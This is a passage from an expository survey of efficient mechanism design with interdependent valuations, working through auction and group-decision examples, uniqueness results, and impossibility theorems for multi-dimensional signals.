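Changing the price rule would not restore dominance. Suppose bidder 2 reports 7. For the decision to be efficient when both bidders are honest, bidder 1 must win with any signal above 7 and lose with any signal below it. Honesty is then optimal for bidder 1 only if the price makes bidder 1 indifferent between winning and losing at a signal of 7. That price is 10.5 if bidder 2's true signal is 7 and 8.5 if it is 3. A dominant strategy has to be best in both cases, but the seller sees the same reports in both and can charge only one price. Ex post incentive compatibility considers only the case in which bidder 2's report is true, so a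 price of 10.5 is enough.

By the revelation principle, no indirect auction can do better in this example. The problem also arises outside auctions. Jehiel and Moldovanu report that Williams and Radner (1988), in *Informational Externalities and the Scope of Efficient Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, showed for a broad class of group decisions that an efficient dominant-strategy mechanism does not generally exist when valuations are interdependent.

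### A counterpart of the Green-Laffont theorem

If we require only ex post incentive compatibility, the uniqueness half of the theorem holds again. Suppose bidder 2 is known to have honestly reported a signal of 6. As in the first step of the 1977 proof, bidder 1's transfer can then depend only on whether they win. Bidder 1 must want to win if their signal is just above 6 and lose if it is just below. Since the item is worth 9 to bidder 1 when both signals are 6, winning must cost exactly 9 more than losing. The designer can still choose only a sum that bidder 1 receives whether they win or lose, which may depend on bidder 2's signal.

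A similar argument works for more than one item. Fix everyone's signal except i's, and let U_i(θ) be i's utility when all are honest. The payoff equivalence argument from the Bayesian case gives

U_i(θ) = U_i(0, θ_−i) + ∫₀^θ_i (∂v_i/∂θ_i)(x*(s, θ_−i), s, θ_−i) ds.

The efficient decision rule determines the integral, so agent i's utility can differ between two efficient mechanisms only in the first term, which depends on the others' signals alone.

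To compare this result with the Groves formula, let S_i(x, θ) be the others' total valuation of decision x, which now depends on i's signal as well. Rearranging gives the transfer

t_i(θ) = S_i(x*(θ), θ) − ∫₀^θ_i (∂S_i/∂θ_i)(x*(s, θ_−i), s, θ_−i) ds + h_i(θ_−i).

Without the integral, this is the Groves formula. The integral subtracts the direct effect of i's signal on the others' valuations, leaving only the effect of changing the decision. With private values, there is no direct effect, so the integral is zero.

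In the example, as bidder 1's signal rises from 0 to 6, bidder 2 keeps the item and its value to bidder 2 rises from 6 to 9. The formula leaves out this increase. When bidder 1's signal passes 6, the item goes to bidder 1 instead. Bidder 2 loses the item, which is worth 9 to bidder 2, so bidder 1's transfer falls by 9.

Perry and Reny (1999), in *An Ex-Post Efficient Auction*, proved the result for auctions of identical units, as a theorem about the seller's revenue. If two ex post incentive compatible mechanisms allocate the units in the same way and give each bidder the same utility at the lowest possible signal, they raise the same revenue at every profile of signals. The proof fixes each bidder's transfer separately and therefore also establishes uniqueness. It relies on these conditions:

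- Each bidder's signal is a single number from an interval.
- Valuations are continuously differentiable and never fall when a signal rises.
- A bidder values each additional unit no more than the one before.
- Single crossing holds strictly, so the efficient allocation is unique at almost every profile of signals.

As in the private-value case, gaps between possible signals would weaken the result. If bidder 1's signal could only be 2 or 8 and bidder 2's was 6, any price from 5 to 11 would give bidder 1 no reason to misreport.

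Izmalkov says the theorem establishes the "uniqueness of the marginal prices". In their 2019 article, Chung and Ely state that every direct mechanism with an efficient ex post equilibrium is a generalized VCG mechanism, which is the statement closest in form to Green and Laffont's. They write out the free terms for bidders with symmetric, linear valuations, but give no proof.

Green and Laffont's 1977 theorem allows any valuation functions over any set of decisions, and its formula uses only the valuations that agents report. With interdependent valuations, the formula also depends on how signals affect valuations, so the family of efficient, truthful mechanisms is different for each set of valuation functions. The interdependent result is still stronger than the Bayesian version of payoff equivalence in one respect, because it fixes transfers at every profile of signals, even if the signals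 are correlated.

### How much the free terms can do

Perry and Reny give an example that shows how much revenue can vary within the family. Signals lie between 0 and 1, and the bidders' valuations are

v_1 = 2 + 3θ_1 + θ_2 and v_2 = 2θ_1 + 2θ_2.

Bidder 1 should always win. In a second-price auction, it is an ex post equilibrium for bidder 1 to bid 3 + 3θ_1 and bidder 2 to bid 2θ_2. It is also an equilibrium if bidder 2 bids 1 + θ_2 instead. When θ_2 is 0.5, bidder 1 pays 1 in the first equilibrium and 1.5 in the second. The generalized Vickrey auction charges 2.5, which is bidder 1's value for the item when θ_1 is 0. No efficient, ex post incentive compatible mechanism can charge more without making some types of bidder 1 worse off than if they had stayed out.

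As in the private-value case, uniqueness also makes impossibility proofs easier. Suppose two siblings want to share an inherited piano efficiently and with no money left over, and their valuations follow the formulas in the first example. Whoever wins must pay 1.5 times the other's signal, apart from the free terms. For the transfers to add up to zero, we need

h_1(θ_2) + h_2(θ_1) = 1.5 × the lower of the two signals.

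Let θ_1 be either 2 or 4 and θ_2 either 3 or 5. Adding the equations for (2, 3) and (4, 5) gives 3 + 6 = 9 for the sum of the four h terms. Adding those for (2, 5) and (4, 3) gives 3 + 4.5 = 7.5 for the same sum. The sum cannot equal both, so no ex post incentive compatible mechanism can be efficient and balance the budget.

### What the seller has to know

To run the generalized Vickrey auction as a direct mechanism, the seller must know every bidder's valuation function. Much of the later work is a search for auctions that reach the same result without this knowledge.

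With two bidders, an ordinary second-price auction is enough. According to Perry and Reny, Maskin showed in 1992 that each bidder can bid what the item would be worth to them if the two valuations were tied. In the first example, bidder 1 bids 8 + 8/2 = 12 and bidder 2 bids 6 + 6/2 = 9. Bidder 1 wins and pays 9, which is the generalized Vickrey price. The seller needs only the two bids.

This fails with three bidders. Perry and Reny use an example from Dasgupta and Maskin, which is easier to follow with signals between 0 and 10:

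- v_1 = 3θ_1 + θ_2 + 2θ_3
- v_2 = 2θ_1 + 3θ_2 + θ_3
- v_3 = 3θ_3.

Suppose bidders 1 and 2 both have a signal of 5. If bidder 3's signal is 6, the three valuations are 32, 31 and 18, so bidder 1 should win. If it is 4, the valuations are 28, 29 and 12, so bidder 2 should win. But neither bidder 1 nor bidder 2 knows bidder 3's signal, so their sealed bids cannot reflect it.

Dasgupta and Maskin's solution is to let bidders make *contingent bids*, in which they state how much they would pay given each possible valuation the others might have. In the earlier example, the two bidders have signals of 8 and 6. Bidder 1 knows that if the item is worth v_2 to bidder 2, then θ_2 must be v_2 − 4. Bidder 1 therefore bids 6 + v_2/2, and bidder 2 similarly bids 4.5 + v_1/2. The seller looks for a pair of valuations consistent with both bids and finds 11 and 10, so bidder 1 wins. To set the price, the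 seller lowers bidder 1's valuation until it equals bidder 2's bid at that valuation. This gives a price of 9, since 4.5 + 9/2 = 9.

With two bidders, each bid function has to be right only at the point where the two valuations are equal. A bidder who knows nothing about the rival can submit a constant bid and do about as well as in an ordinary second-price auction. With more bidders, several sets of valuations may fit the bids. The seller then publishes the bids and asks everyone to identify the true valuations, and nobody gets the item if their answers conflict. The method also works for goods that are not identical, but Izmalkov considers it complex for both the bidders and the seller.

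In *An efficient auction* (2002), Perry and Reny instead have bidders compete in pairs over at most two rounds. In the simplest version, bidders announce their signals in the first round, and in the second each submits a separate bid against every rival, again equal to what the item would be worth if the two of them were tied. In the three-bidder example with a third signal of 6, bidder 1 bids 32.5 against bidder 2, who bids 29 in return. Bidder 1 also outbids bidder 3, who bids 18, and pays 29, which is the higher of the two rivals' bids and equals the generalized Vickrey price.

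The seller does not need to know anything about the valuations. But the first-round incentive is weak, because in equilibrium a bidder's own announcement has no effect on their payoff. Perry and Reny's working paper addresses this by replacing the announcements with bids that reveal the signals and limit how low a bidder's later bids can be.

| Design | What bidders submit | What the seller must know | Goods |
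|---|---|---|---|
| Direct mechanism | Signals | All the valuation functions and possible signals | Identical units, in Ausubel's version |
| Contingent bids | A bid for every combination of the others' valuations | None of the valuation functions | Identical or different |
| Pairwise bids | Signals or opening bids, then bids against each rival | None of the valuation functions | Identical units |

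The last two designs still require bidders to know a good deal about how their valuations are related.

Ascending auctions are easier for bidders, but it is hard to design them to reach the right prices. In Ausubel's *An Efficient Ascending-Bid Auction for Multiple Objects*, the price rises and a bidder wins a unit when the others' remaining demand no longer covers it. With private values, the outcome is the same as in Vickrey's auction. Izmalkov explains why it can fail when values are interdependent. Suppose two units are for sale and bidders 1 and 2 should each win one. The price of bidder 1's unit depends on what the others' valuations would be if bidder 1 had a lower signal. At that lower signal, bidder 2 might be the bidder who should narrowly miss out. For bidder 1 to win a unit at that price, someone has to drop out at that price, but if bidder 2 does, bidder 2 cannot win the other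 unit. Izmalkov's auction avoids the problem by first finding the winners and then holding further ascending auctions only to set their prices.

Perry and Reny also found an efficient equilibrium in a simplified version of the ascending auction that the US Federal Communications Commission uses to sell radio spectrum. This equilibrium leads to the generalized Vickrey prices, so identical licences can sell for different amounts. But they warn that it can be unnatural when some bidders should win nothing, since those bidders might as well keep bidding on cheap licences.

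### Decisions that affect everyone

Jehiel and Moldovanu extended the one-signal result to any finite number of decisions, with valuations that are linear in the signals. Their *weak congruence condition* applies to every pair of decisions x and y. If an agent's signal raises that agent's own valuation more under x than under y, it must also raise the total valuation of all the agents more under x.

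In an auction, this amounts to single crossing. A bidder's signal raises their own valuation only if they win, so single crossing requires the signal to add more to the total when they win than when a rival does. The drilling example violates this because driller 1's signal adds 2 per unit of oil to the total if driller 1 wins and 3 if driller 2 wins.

For public goods, the condition can be less demanding. In Bergemann and Morris's formula, γ is the weight on the others' signals, and it must be below 1 if an item goes to one winner. Their public-good example has no such limit, because a higher signal makes additional units more valuable to the agent and to everyone else. The condition could fail if a signal that raised one agent's value greatly reduced the value to others. Suppose a higher signal for a farmer makes a dam more valuable to the farmer but reduces its value to a fishing village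 by twice as much. The farmer then wants the dam more, but its total value is lower, so the case for building it is weaker.

Under weak congruence, the efficient decision moves through the list in one direction as an agent's signal rises. Each time the decision changes, the agent's transfer changes by the difference in the others' total valuation between the old and new decisions, evaluated at the signal where the two tie. Jehiel and Moldovanu showed that weak congruence is sufficient for an efficient mechanism whose transfers do not depend on the distribution of signals. They trace the idea of charging people for their cumulative effect on others to Arthur Pigou.

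The argument from borders between decisions also gives uniqueness here, because it determines how much an agent's transfer must change at each tie. Both halves of a characterization therefore hold for these problems if each agent has one signal, drawn from an interval, and the inequalities are strict.

### Equilibria in which the wrong bidder wins

The generalized Vickrey auction can also have inefficient ex post equilibria, and Chung and Ely showed how to construct them. Suppose the first two-bidder example is run as a second-price auction, and the bidders follow their usual strategies except when their signals are between 4 and 6. In that range, bidder 1 bids aggressively, at 6 + θ_1/2, and bidder 2 cautiously, at 4 + θ_2/2.

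If the signals are 4.5 and 5.5, bidder 1 bids 8.25 and bidder 2 bids 6.75. Bidder 1 wins an item worth 7.25 to them and pays 6.75. The efficient outcome would give the item to bidder 2, who values it at 7.75, but outbidding bidder 1 would cost 8.25. Neither bidder would want to change their bid even after learning both signals. This is consistent with the uniqueness of efficient transfers because the equilibrium's decision rule is not the efficient one.

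A second-price auction with private values also has inefficient equilibria, but they require dominated bids. A bid is dominated if some other bid is never worse and sometimes better. With interdependent values, the bids above may not be dominated, especially if the bidders depart from their usual strategies only in a narrow range.

Chung and Ely therefore asked what happens if bidders repeatedly rule out dominated strategies. Suppose both bidders in the direct version of the example know that neither will report a signal more than e away from the truth. A bidder with signal θ who wins against a report of r pays 1.5r. The item is worth θ plus half the rival's true signal, which is at most e away from r, so the gain from winning is within e/2 of θ − r. A bidder who reports more than e/2 above or below the truth would do better by reporting closer to it. If e starts at 10, the next limits are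 5, 2.5 and 1.25, and eventually only truthful reports remain.

With a third bidder whose signal also counts for half, the two rivals' lies can add up to twice as much. The limit then stays at e, so the process makes no progress. For symmetric, linear valuations with three or more bidders, Chung and Ely proved that repeated elimination leads to the efficient outcome if and only if γ is below 1/(n − 1). Single crossing is enough for two bidders, even with asymmetric valuations or several identical units. Their proof allows many orders of elimination, as long as bidders eventually rule out every dominated strategy.

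The negative result for three or more bidders applies only to direct mechanisms. Chung and Ely showed by example that the revelation principle fails for repeated elimination, so an indirect auction might still lead bidders to the efficient outcome when γ is too large. Dasgupta and Maskin were confident that extra rules could remove the unwanted equilibria from their auction, though the rules would make it more complicated.

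## Several signals per agent: efficient mechanisms generally do not exist, 1992 to 2008

A telephone company that surveys a region before a licence auction learns how many customers there are and what it would cost to reach them with its own network. Rivals would change their bids if they knew the number of customers, but not if they knew the company's costs. In the generalized Vickrey auction, each bidder reports only one number, which cannot convey both what the licence is worth to the company and what its findings mean for the other bidders.

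Asking for two numbers doesn't solve the problem. Jehiel and Moldovanu credit Maskin with the observation, in 1992, that an efficient auction generally does not exist when a buyer's valuation depends on several signals. Some combinations of signals leave the buyer's own valuation unchanged, so the buyer has no reason to reveal which of them is true, even if the answer determines who should win. (A mechanism that settles the transfers after the agents have experienced the result can sometimes avoid this.)

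### Low costs or many customers

A version of Jehiel and Moldovanu's example shows the difficulty. Two companies want a licence, which is worth

v_i = p_i + (c_1 + c_2)/2

to company i. The private part p_i reflects the company's own network, and c_i is what its survey found about demand, which matters equally to both companies. Suppose everybody knows that p_2 is 5.5 and c_2 is 2, while company 1 has privately found one of the following:

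| Company 1's findings | Value to company 1 | Value to company 2 | Efficient winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| p_1 = 6, c_1 = 2 | 8 | 7.5 | Company 1 |
| p_1 = 4, c_1 = 6 | 8 | 9.5 | Company 2 |

Company 1 values the licence at 8 in both cases, so any offer that appeals to it in one case appeals to it equally in the other. A price of exactly 8 would make company 1 indifferent between winning and losing, so it would have no reason to lie. But if p_1 were 0.1 higher in each row, company 1 would value the licence at 8.1 and want to win in both cases at that price, although company 2 should still win in the second. A price can make company 1 indifferent at only one valuation, but its valuation can lie anywhere in an interval.

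The problem remains if company 2's findings are private too. Let m_i = p_i + c_i/2, so that

v_1 = m_1 + c_2/2 and v_2 = m_2 + c_1/2.

For a fixed m_1, c_1 does not affect company 1's own valuation, but it raises company 2's. If the companies' signals are statistically independent, all types of company 1 with the same m_1 expect the same payoff from any given report, so their payoff from reporting honestly depends only on m_1. By the envelope argument, the slope of this payoff as a function of m_1 is each type's chance of winning. Types with the same m_1 must therefore have the same chance of winning, except perhaps at isolated values of m_1. But in an efficient auction, that chance would fall as c_1 rises with m_1 held fixed.

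Jehiel and Moldovanu proved a general version for group decisions. If a decision is sometimes efficient and sometimes not, and an agent who cares about it also has separate information that affects only another agent's value for it, then no efficient mechanism exists. They also showed that even weak interdependence rules out efficiency. If each company gave the other's survey only a tiny weight, an efficient auction would still be impossible, although the loss from choosing the wrong company could then be made very small.

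Packing both numbers into one signal, for instance by alternating their digits, doesn't help. Bikhchandani (2006), in *Ex post implementation in environments with private goods*, explains that the valuations would no longer be continuous in the packed signal or rise with it, and the results for one signal depend on assumptions of this kind.

Correlated signals could help more. If a high c_1 made a high c_2 more likely, two types with the same m_1 would have different beliefs about company 2, and side bets on company 2's findings could separate them. Bikhchandani cites a 2004 result by McLean and Postlewaite that efficient Bayesian mechanisms are possible with correlated signals. But side bets cannot help in the case shown in the table, because company 2's findings are already public.

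A seller who can learn only m_1 has to estimate c_1 from it. Suppose the two rows of the table are equally likely and are the only findings that give an m_1 of 7. The licence is then worth 8.5 to company 2 on average, so the seller should give it to company 2, although half of the time this loses 0.5 in value. Dasgupta and Maskin proposed reducing the problem to one signal in this way. If the reduced problem has an efficient mechanism, no truthful mechanism achieves a higher expected total value in the original problem. The seller must know the probabilities to compute the estimate.

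### Two studios

The seller in the licence example has only one price to draw out two pieces of information. Jehiel and Moldovanu's main result, published in 2001, shows that efficiency can fail even when there are as many prices as pieces of information. In their model, each agent has one signal about each decision, and the mechanism can attach a different transfer to each decision.

Suppose Ann and Ben are choosing a studio to share, and only Ann has visited the two candidates. Studio A has good light, which is worth s_A to each of them. Studio B has a kiln, which is worth s_B to Ann and nothing to Ben. Ben would also get z from studio B for reasons of his own. The total values are

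2s_A for studio A and s_B + z for studio B.

Suppose first that everybody knows z is 2. The studios tie at a total of 2 if s_A is 1 and s_B is 0, and at a total of 4 if s_A and s_B are both 2. Ann must be indifferent at both ties, or she would lie when her findings were slightly different. At the first tie, A is worth 1 more to her than B, so choosing A must cost her 1 more. At the second tie, the studios are worth the same to her, so choosing A must cost her nothing extra. No transfers can satisfy both requirements.

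If A costs Ann 1 more than B and her findings are 2 for the light and 1.5 for the kiln, she will lie to get B, although A has the higher total (4 against 3.5). If A costs her the same as B and her findings are 1 for the light and 0.5 for the kiln, she will lie to get A, although B has the higher total (2.5 against 2).

On a graph with s_A on the horizontal axis and s_B on the vertical axis, the ties lie on a line of slope 2. The points where Ann is indifferent lie on a line of slope 1, because the light and the kiln count equally in her own valuation. Transfers can shift Ann's line up or down but can't change its slope.

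### The same journey by two routes

If z is private, honesty has to be best for Ann only on average over z, which gives the designer more freedom. It still isn't enough. Let s_A and s_B lie between 0 and 3, and let z be equally likely to be anywhere between −3 and 6. The efficient rule then chooses studio A with probability

q_A = (2s_A − s_B + 3)/9

and studio B with probability q_B = 1 − q_A. By the envelope argument, Ann's average payoff rises at the rate q_A as s_A rises, and at the rate q_B as s_B rises.

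Adding up these rates should give how much better off Ann is when both findings are 3 than when both are 0. If we raise s_A first, her payoff rises by 2, and raising s_B then adds 0.5, for a total of 2.5. If we raise s_B first, her payoff rises by 2.5, and raising s_A then adds 1, for a total of 3.5. Ann's payoff can't depend on the order in which we add, so no transfers can make honesty best under the efficient rule. Jehiel and Moldovanu compare the requirement to climbing a mountain, where the height gained is the same by every path.

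Their general model has any finite number of decisions. Agent i has a signal θ_i(x) about each decision x, and valuations are linear:

v_j(x, θ) = Σ_i w_ij(x) θ_i(x),

where w_ij(x) is the weight of i's signal in j's valuation. Different agents' signals are statistically independent, but one agent's signals about different decisions may be related. Each agent's possible signals form a bounded convex set, and every part of that set has positive probability density.

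Let q_i(x) be the chance of decision x when agent i reports honestly. By the envelope argument, i's average payoff rises at the rate w_ii(x)q_i(x) as θ_i(x) rises. These rates, one for each decision, form a vector Q_i(θ_i) at every possible type of agent i. Jehiel and Moldovanu proved that a mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible if and only if two conditions hold for every agent:

- *Q_i is conservative.* Adding up the rates between two types gives the same total along every path, and this total equals the difference in average payoff between the two types.
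- *Q_i is monotone.* For any two types θ_i and θ_i′, (θ_i − θ_i′) · (Q_i(θ_i) − Q_i(θ_i′)) ≥ 0. Better news about a decision, with everything else unchanged, can therefore never make that decision less likely.

With one signal per agent, types lie on a line and only one direct path connects any two of them, so monotonicity is the only restriction on the decision rule. Because monotonicity is an inequality, many different valuations can satisfy it. With several signals, the first condition also imposes equations.

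### The congruence condition

If the q_i change smoothly, a conservative Q_i must have equal cross-derivatives. For any two decisions x and y,

w_ii(x) ∂q_i(x)/∂θ_i(y) = w_ii(y) ∂q_i(y)/∂θ_i(x).

Efficiency determines both derivatives. Let W_i(x) be the sum of w_ij(x) over all agents j, which is the effect of i's signal on the total value of x. If θ_i(y) rises slightly, y replaces x in some cases where the two were almost tied for best, and the probability of these cases is proportional to W_i(y). If θ_i(x) rises instead, x replaces y in the near-ties on the other side, with a probability proportional to W_i(x). The constant of proportionality is the same. Substituting these effects gives the *congruence condition*:

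w_ii(x)/w_ii(y) = W_i(x)/W_i(y).

The left side is a private rate of substitution. It measures how much better the news about y would have to be for agent i to value it as much as slightly better news about x. The right side is the social rate, which is the same measure for the whole group. In the studio example, the private rate is 1 and the social rate is 2.

The condition must hold for every agent and every pair of decisions that can tie for best. If valuations are not linear, similar conditions apply to the average rates over the cases where two decisions tie. The weak congruence condition for one signal per agent requires only that a signal's private and social effects rank the decisions in the same order.

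Jehiel and Moldovanu call the failure of the congruence condition *generic*, meaning that the weights satisfying it form a closed set of measure zero. Suppose the light is worth k_A s_A to Ben and the kiln is worth k_B s_B to him. Ann's private rate is still 1, and the social rate is (1 + k_A)/(1 + k_B), so the condition holds only if k_A and k_B are equal. Two weights drawn at random from an interval are equal with probability zero.

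Private values satisfy the condition because k_A and k_B are then both zero, so Ann's signals affect the total exactly as they affect her own valuation. The condition also holds when each signal affects everyone's valuation equally, as it would if Ben valued both the light and the kiln as much as Ann does.

An exception with measure zero can still be important. Private values are one such exception, and they can arise for a reason rather than by numerical coincidence, as when someone buys a painting for their own wall. It is much harder to think of a reason why Ben should care about the kiln in exactly the same proportion as he cares about the light.

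### Auctions of several objects

The result applies whenever at least one agent has two or more signals, so it is a serious problem for auctions of different objects. A bidder for several licences typically has separate information about each bundle. Even a bidder for a single licence can have several signals. In Jehiel and Moldovanu's working paper, firms bid for the right to use an innovation and then compete in the same market. Each firm privately knows how the innovation would change its fixed and marginal costs. The two kinds of cost affect competition differently, so no single number can summarize them. Every firm's profit also depends on which other firms get a licence.

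*Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2006) makes an exception for auctions of several objects in which the allocation problem separates across objects. Suppose two unrelated paintings are for sale, each bidder has one signal about each, and no bidder cares who wins the other painting or gains extra from owning both. A bidder's chance of winning one painting then depends only on the signal about that painting. Both cross-derivatives are zero and therefore equal. If each painting satisfies single crossing, the seller can hold two generalized Vickrey auctions.

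When the efficient rule is impossible, the best alternative is often hard to find. With two decisions, the designer can reduce an agent's signals to one number, as in the licence auction. In the studio example, that number is s_A − s_B, since types with the same difference have the same preferences between the studios. With three or more decisions that matter to an agent, each pair of decisions produces its own set of lines, with no obvious way to combine them into one number. The designer must then search for a monotone and conservative vector field that maximizes expected total value. Jehiel and Moldovanu left this problem for later work.

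### Uniqueness without existence

The theorem that leads to the impossibility also contains a uniqueness result, which Jehiel and Moldovanu state in a footnote. This result extends payoff equivalence to interdependent values with several signals, so the probabilities of the decisions determine an agent's expected transfers up to a constant.

The uniqueness part of a characterization therefore still holds, but the existence part fails because no efficient truthful mechanism exists for most valuations of this kind.

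The uniqueness result does restrict transfers in the exceptional cases. Suppose Ben values the kiln as much as Ann does, so the totals are 2s_A and 2s_B + z. The studios tie when s_A − s_B equals z/2. Ann must be indifferent between them at a tie, so she must pay z/2 more if A is chosen than if B is. By similar reasoning, Ben must pay s_A − s_B more if B is chosen than if A is. These transfers make honest reporting ex post incentive compatible, and the designer can change them only by adding amounts that do not depend on the recipient's own report.

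### When only constant rules remain

If Ann and Ben give up efficiency, they still have many truthful rules in the original example. They could choose studio A whenever s_A − s_B exceeds some threshold that rises with z, and suitable transfers would make this rule ex post incentive compatible. Jehiel and colleagues proved in *The Limits of ex post Implementation* (2006) that settings like this are exceptional. In generic settings with several signals per agent, the only deterministic rules that are ex post incentive compatible are constant ones, which choose the same decision whatever the agents know.

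Short versions of the theorem often leave out conditions that turn out to matter. Jehiel and Moldovanu's 2006 survey, for example, summarizes it as covering "any choice function". The conditions are as follows:

- The rule is deterministic, so it never chooses a decision by lottery.
- Utility is quasilinear, and valuations depend smoothly on the signals.
- Signals are multi-dimensional and vary continuously.
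- For every pair of decisions, at least two agents are not indifferent between them.
- The valuation functions are generic among all smooth interdependent valuations, by both a topological and a measure-theoretic standard.

Bikhchandani draws attention to the fourth condition. *Ex-post implementation and preference aggregation via potentials* (Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and Moldovanu, 2007) restates the theorem with a stronger version of this condition, in which a change in an agent's own signals can always alter how much more that agent values one decision than another. "Constant" means constant except on a set of signals with probability zero.

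Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues (2006), in *Posterior Implementation vs Ex-Post Implementation*, apply the argument to an auction with two bidders. Each bidder has two signals, p_i and c_i, between 0 and 1, and the item is worth

v_1 = p_1 + c_1c_2 and v_2 = p_2 + c_1c_2.

The term c_1c_2 is the same for both, so the bidder with the higher p should win. If the seller must sell the item to one of them, bidder 1 must be just willing to win at exactly the signals where bidder 2 is just willing to lose.

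Let T_2(p_1, c_1) be the extra amount that winning costs bidder 2, which can depend only on bidder 1's signals. Start at a point where both bidders are indifferent:

1. Raise p_1 slightly. Winning becomes more attractive to bidder 1 at the rate 1, so it must become less attractive to bidder 2 at some positive rate λ. Bidder 2's valuation does not depend on p_1, so the price must do this: ∂T_2/∂p_1 = λ.
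2. Raise c_1 instead. Winning becomes more attractive to bidder 1 at the rate c_2. For the two borders to coincide, it must become less attractive to bidder 2 at the rate λc_2. But bidder 2's valuation also rises at the rate c_2, so the price must make up for both: ∂T_2/∂c_1 = (1 + λ)c_2.
3. Now keep bidder 1's signals fixed and consider other types of bidder 2 who would also tie. They have different values of c_2, but neither derivative of T_2 can change, because T_2 depends only on bidder 1's signals. With λ positive, the second equation can't hold for all of them.

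This version of the argument assumes that the price changes smoothly. Jehiel and colleagues show that discontinuous prices don't help, so the only possibility left is to name the winner in advance.

The theorem does not rule out useful Bayesian mechanisms. If the four signals are independent and uniformly distributed, a second-price auction of this item has an equilibrium in which the winner depends on the signals. Each bidder bids what the item would be worth on average if the rival had made the same bid. A bidder who later learned the rival's bid would have no reason to regret their own, but one who learned the rival's signals might, because the rival's c could be much higher than average for that bid.

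### An item that sometimes goes unsold

Bikhchandani found that the same auction does have a useful ex post mechanism if the seller may keep the item. Bidder 1 can buy it for p_2 + c_2, and bidder 2 for p_1 + c_1. If neither wants it at their price, it stays unsold. Neither bidder can affect their own price, so honesty is best for each as long as the other is honest.

If bidder 1 wants to buy, then p_1 + c_1c_2 is greater than p_2 + c_2. Since c_1 is at most 1, p_2 + c_2 is at least p_2 + c_1c_2, which is bidder 2's valuation, so bidder 1 has the higher valuation. By the same argument, if bidder 2 wants to buy, bidder 2 has the higher valuation. The two bidders therefore never both want to buy, and whenever the item is sold, it goes to the bidder with the higher valuation.

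The 2006 theorem does not apply to this mechanism because bidder 1 doesn't care whether bidder 2 gets the item or the seller keeps it. Only bidder 2 has a preference between those two decisions, so the condition about two interested agents fails. The theorem's generic valuations include small effects of other people's purchases on one's own welfare. Bikhchandani argues that auctions of private goods, where buyers care only about what they get, should be treated separately.

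The general mechanism works much like the generalized Vickrey auction. With bidder 2's signals fixed, the seller groups bidder 1's possible combinations of signals by the valuation they give bidder 1. Bidder 2's valuation may vary within a group. Bidder 1 wins only if their valuation exceeds bidder 2's highest possible valuation in the group. The price is usually bidder 1's valuation in the group where these two amounts are equal. With one signal, each group normally contains a single signal value, and the rule reduces to the generalized Vickrey auction. The construction requires continuous valuations that never fall when a signal rises, and a form of single crossing. It extends to more bidders, and to several objects if a bundle is never worth more than the sum of its parts.

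The mechanism is not efficient, because the item tends to stay unsold when the two valuations are close. Bikhchandani also gives a second mechanism for this auction, with prices of p_2 + c_2² for bidder 1 and p_1 + c_1² for bidder 2. These prices are never higher and usually lower, so the item sells more often, but it sometimes goes to the wrong bidder. Suppose bidder 1's signals are p_1 = 0.5 and c_1 = 0.2, and bidder 2's are p_2 = 0.4 and c_2 = 0.8:

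| Rule | Price for bidder 1 | Price for bidder 2 | Who gets the item | Value achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient rule | No truthful prices exist | No truthful prices exist | Bidder 1 | 0.66 |
| First mechanism | 1.20 | 0.70 | Nobody | 0 |
| Second mechanism | 1.04 | 0.54 | Bidder 2 | 0.56 |

The second mechanism achieves at least as much total value as the first at every combination of signals. It is also *constrained efficient*, meaning that no other ex post incentive compatible mechanism does at least as well in every case and better in some. A seller who worries about resale might still prefer the first mechanism, since its winner always has the higher valuation.

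### Valuations with a potential

With private values, Groves transfers give all agents a common goal. Jehiel and colleagues (2007) asked when transfers can do the same under interdependent values. They call such a goal a *cardinal potential*, a function P(x, θ) such that, after transfers that do not depend on agent i's own signals, each agent i's utility from every decision x equals P(x, θ) divided by a positive weight α_i.

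A potential exists exactly when every agent's valuation satisfies

α_i v_i(x, θ) = P(x, θ) + R_i(x, θ_−i).

The term R_i depends only on the other agents' signals, so a transfer can cancel it. The test for smooth valuations is whether the interaction between any two agents' signals has the same effect on both agents' weighted valuations of each decision. Two signals interact when a change in one alters the effect of the other. Private values pass the test because they involve no such interaction, but generic interdependent valuations fail.

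If a potential exists, the mechanism can choose the decision that maximizes it, and honesty is ex post incentive compatible. This remains true if the designer adds a fixed bonus to each decision before choosing. Jehiel and colleagues proved that if signals are multi-dimensional and P is generic, every ex post incentive compatible rule outside this family is constant. Together, these results characterize the truthful rules, which usually do not include the efficient rule.

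Suppose two neighbours are considering a shared workshop, which after costs would be worth p_1 + c_1c_2 to the first and p_2 + c_1c_2 to the second. Here c_i is the i-th neighbour's skill, which is useful only in combination with the other's, and p_i may be negative. The town can pay each neighbour the other's reported p if the workshop goes ahead. Both then want to build whenever

p_1 + p_2 + c_1c_2 > 0,

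and this sum is the potential. But the total value is p_1 + p_2 + 2c_1c_2, since both neighbours benefit from their combined skills. If p_1 is −0.5, p_2 is 0.1 and c_1c_2 is 0.3, the workshop has a total value of 0.2, but the mechanism rejects it because the potential is −0.1. A fixed bonus of 0.2 for building would correct this case and cause mistakes in others. With the second neighbour's signals fixed, the efficient rule gives c_1 twice as much weight relative to p_1 as the first neighbour does, so it fails for the same reason as in the studio example.

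*Separable* valuations allow more rules. Each agent's valuation is then the sum of a part that depends on their own signals and a part that depends only on the others' signals. The designer can ignore the second parts and maximize any weighted sum of the first parts, again with a fixed bonus for each decision. These rules are the affine maximizers that Carbajal studied. Jehiel and colleagues used a theorem that Kevin Roberts proved for private values in 1979 to show that these are the only ex post incentive compatible rules if there are at least three decisions, the rule sometimes chooses each of them, and the own-signal parts can take any values.

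The licence valuations at the start of this section are separable, with m_i as company i's own part. The seller can therefore give the licence to the company with the higher m and charge it p_j + c_j, where j is the losing company. In both rows of the table, m_1 is 7 and m_2 is 6.5, so company 1 wins and pays 7.5. This is efficient in the first row but wastes 1.5 in the second. Such a rule can be efficient when the parts it ignores wouldn't change the decision. For example, suppose everyone's valuation of each decision is their own part plus γ times the sum of the others' own parts. Total value is then proportional to the sum of the own parts, so the rule that maximizes this sum is efficient.

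## Transfers settled after payoffs are known, 2002 onwards

A driller who has worked an oil field knows how much oil it held. By then it is too late to change who gets the drilling rights, but the seller can still use the information to set the transfers. A one-stage mechanism cannot use it because it fixes the transfers together with the decision.

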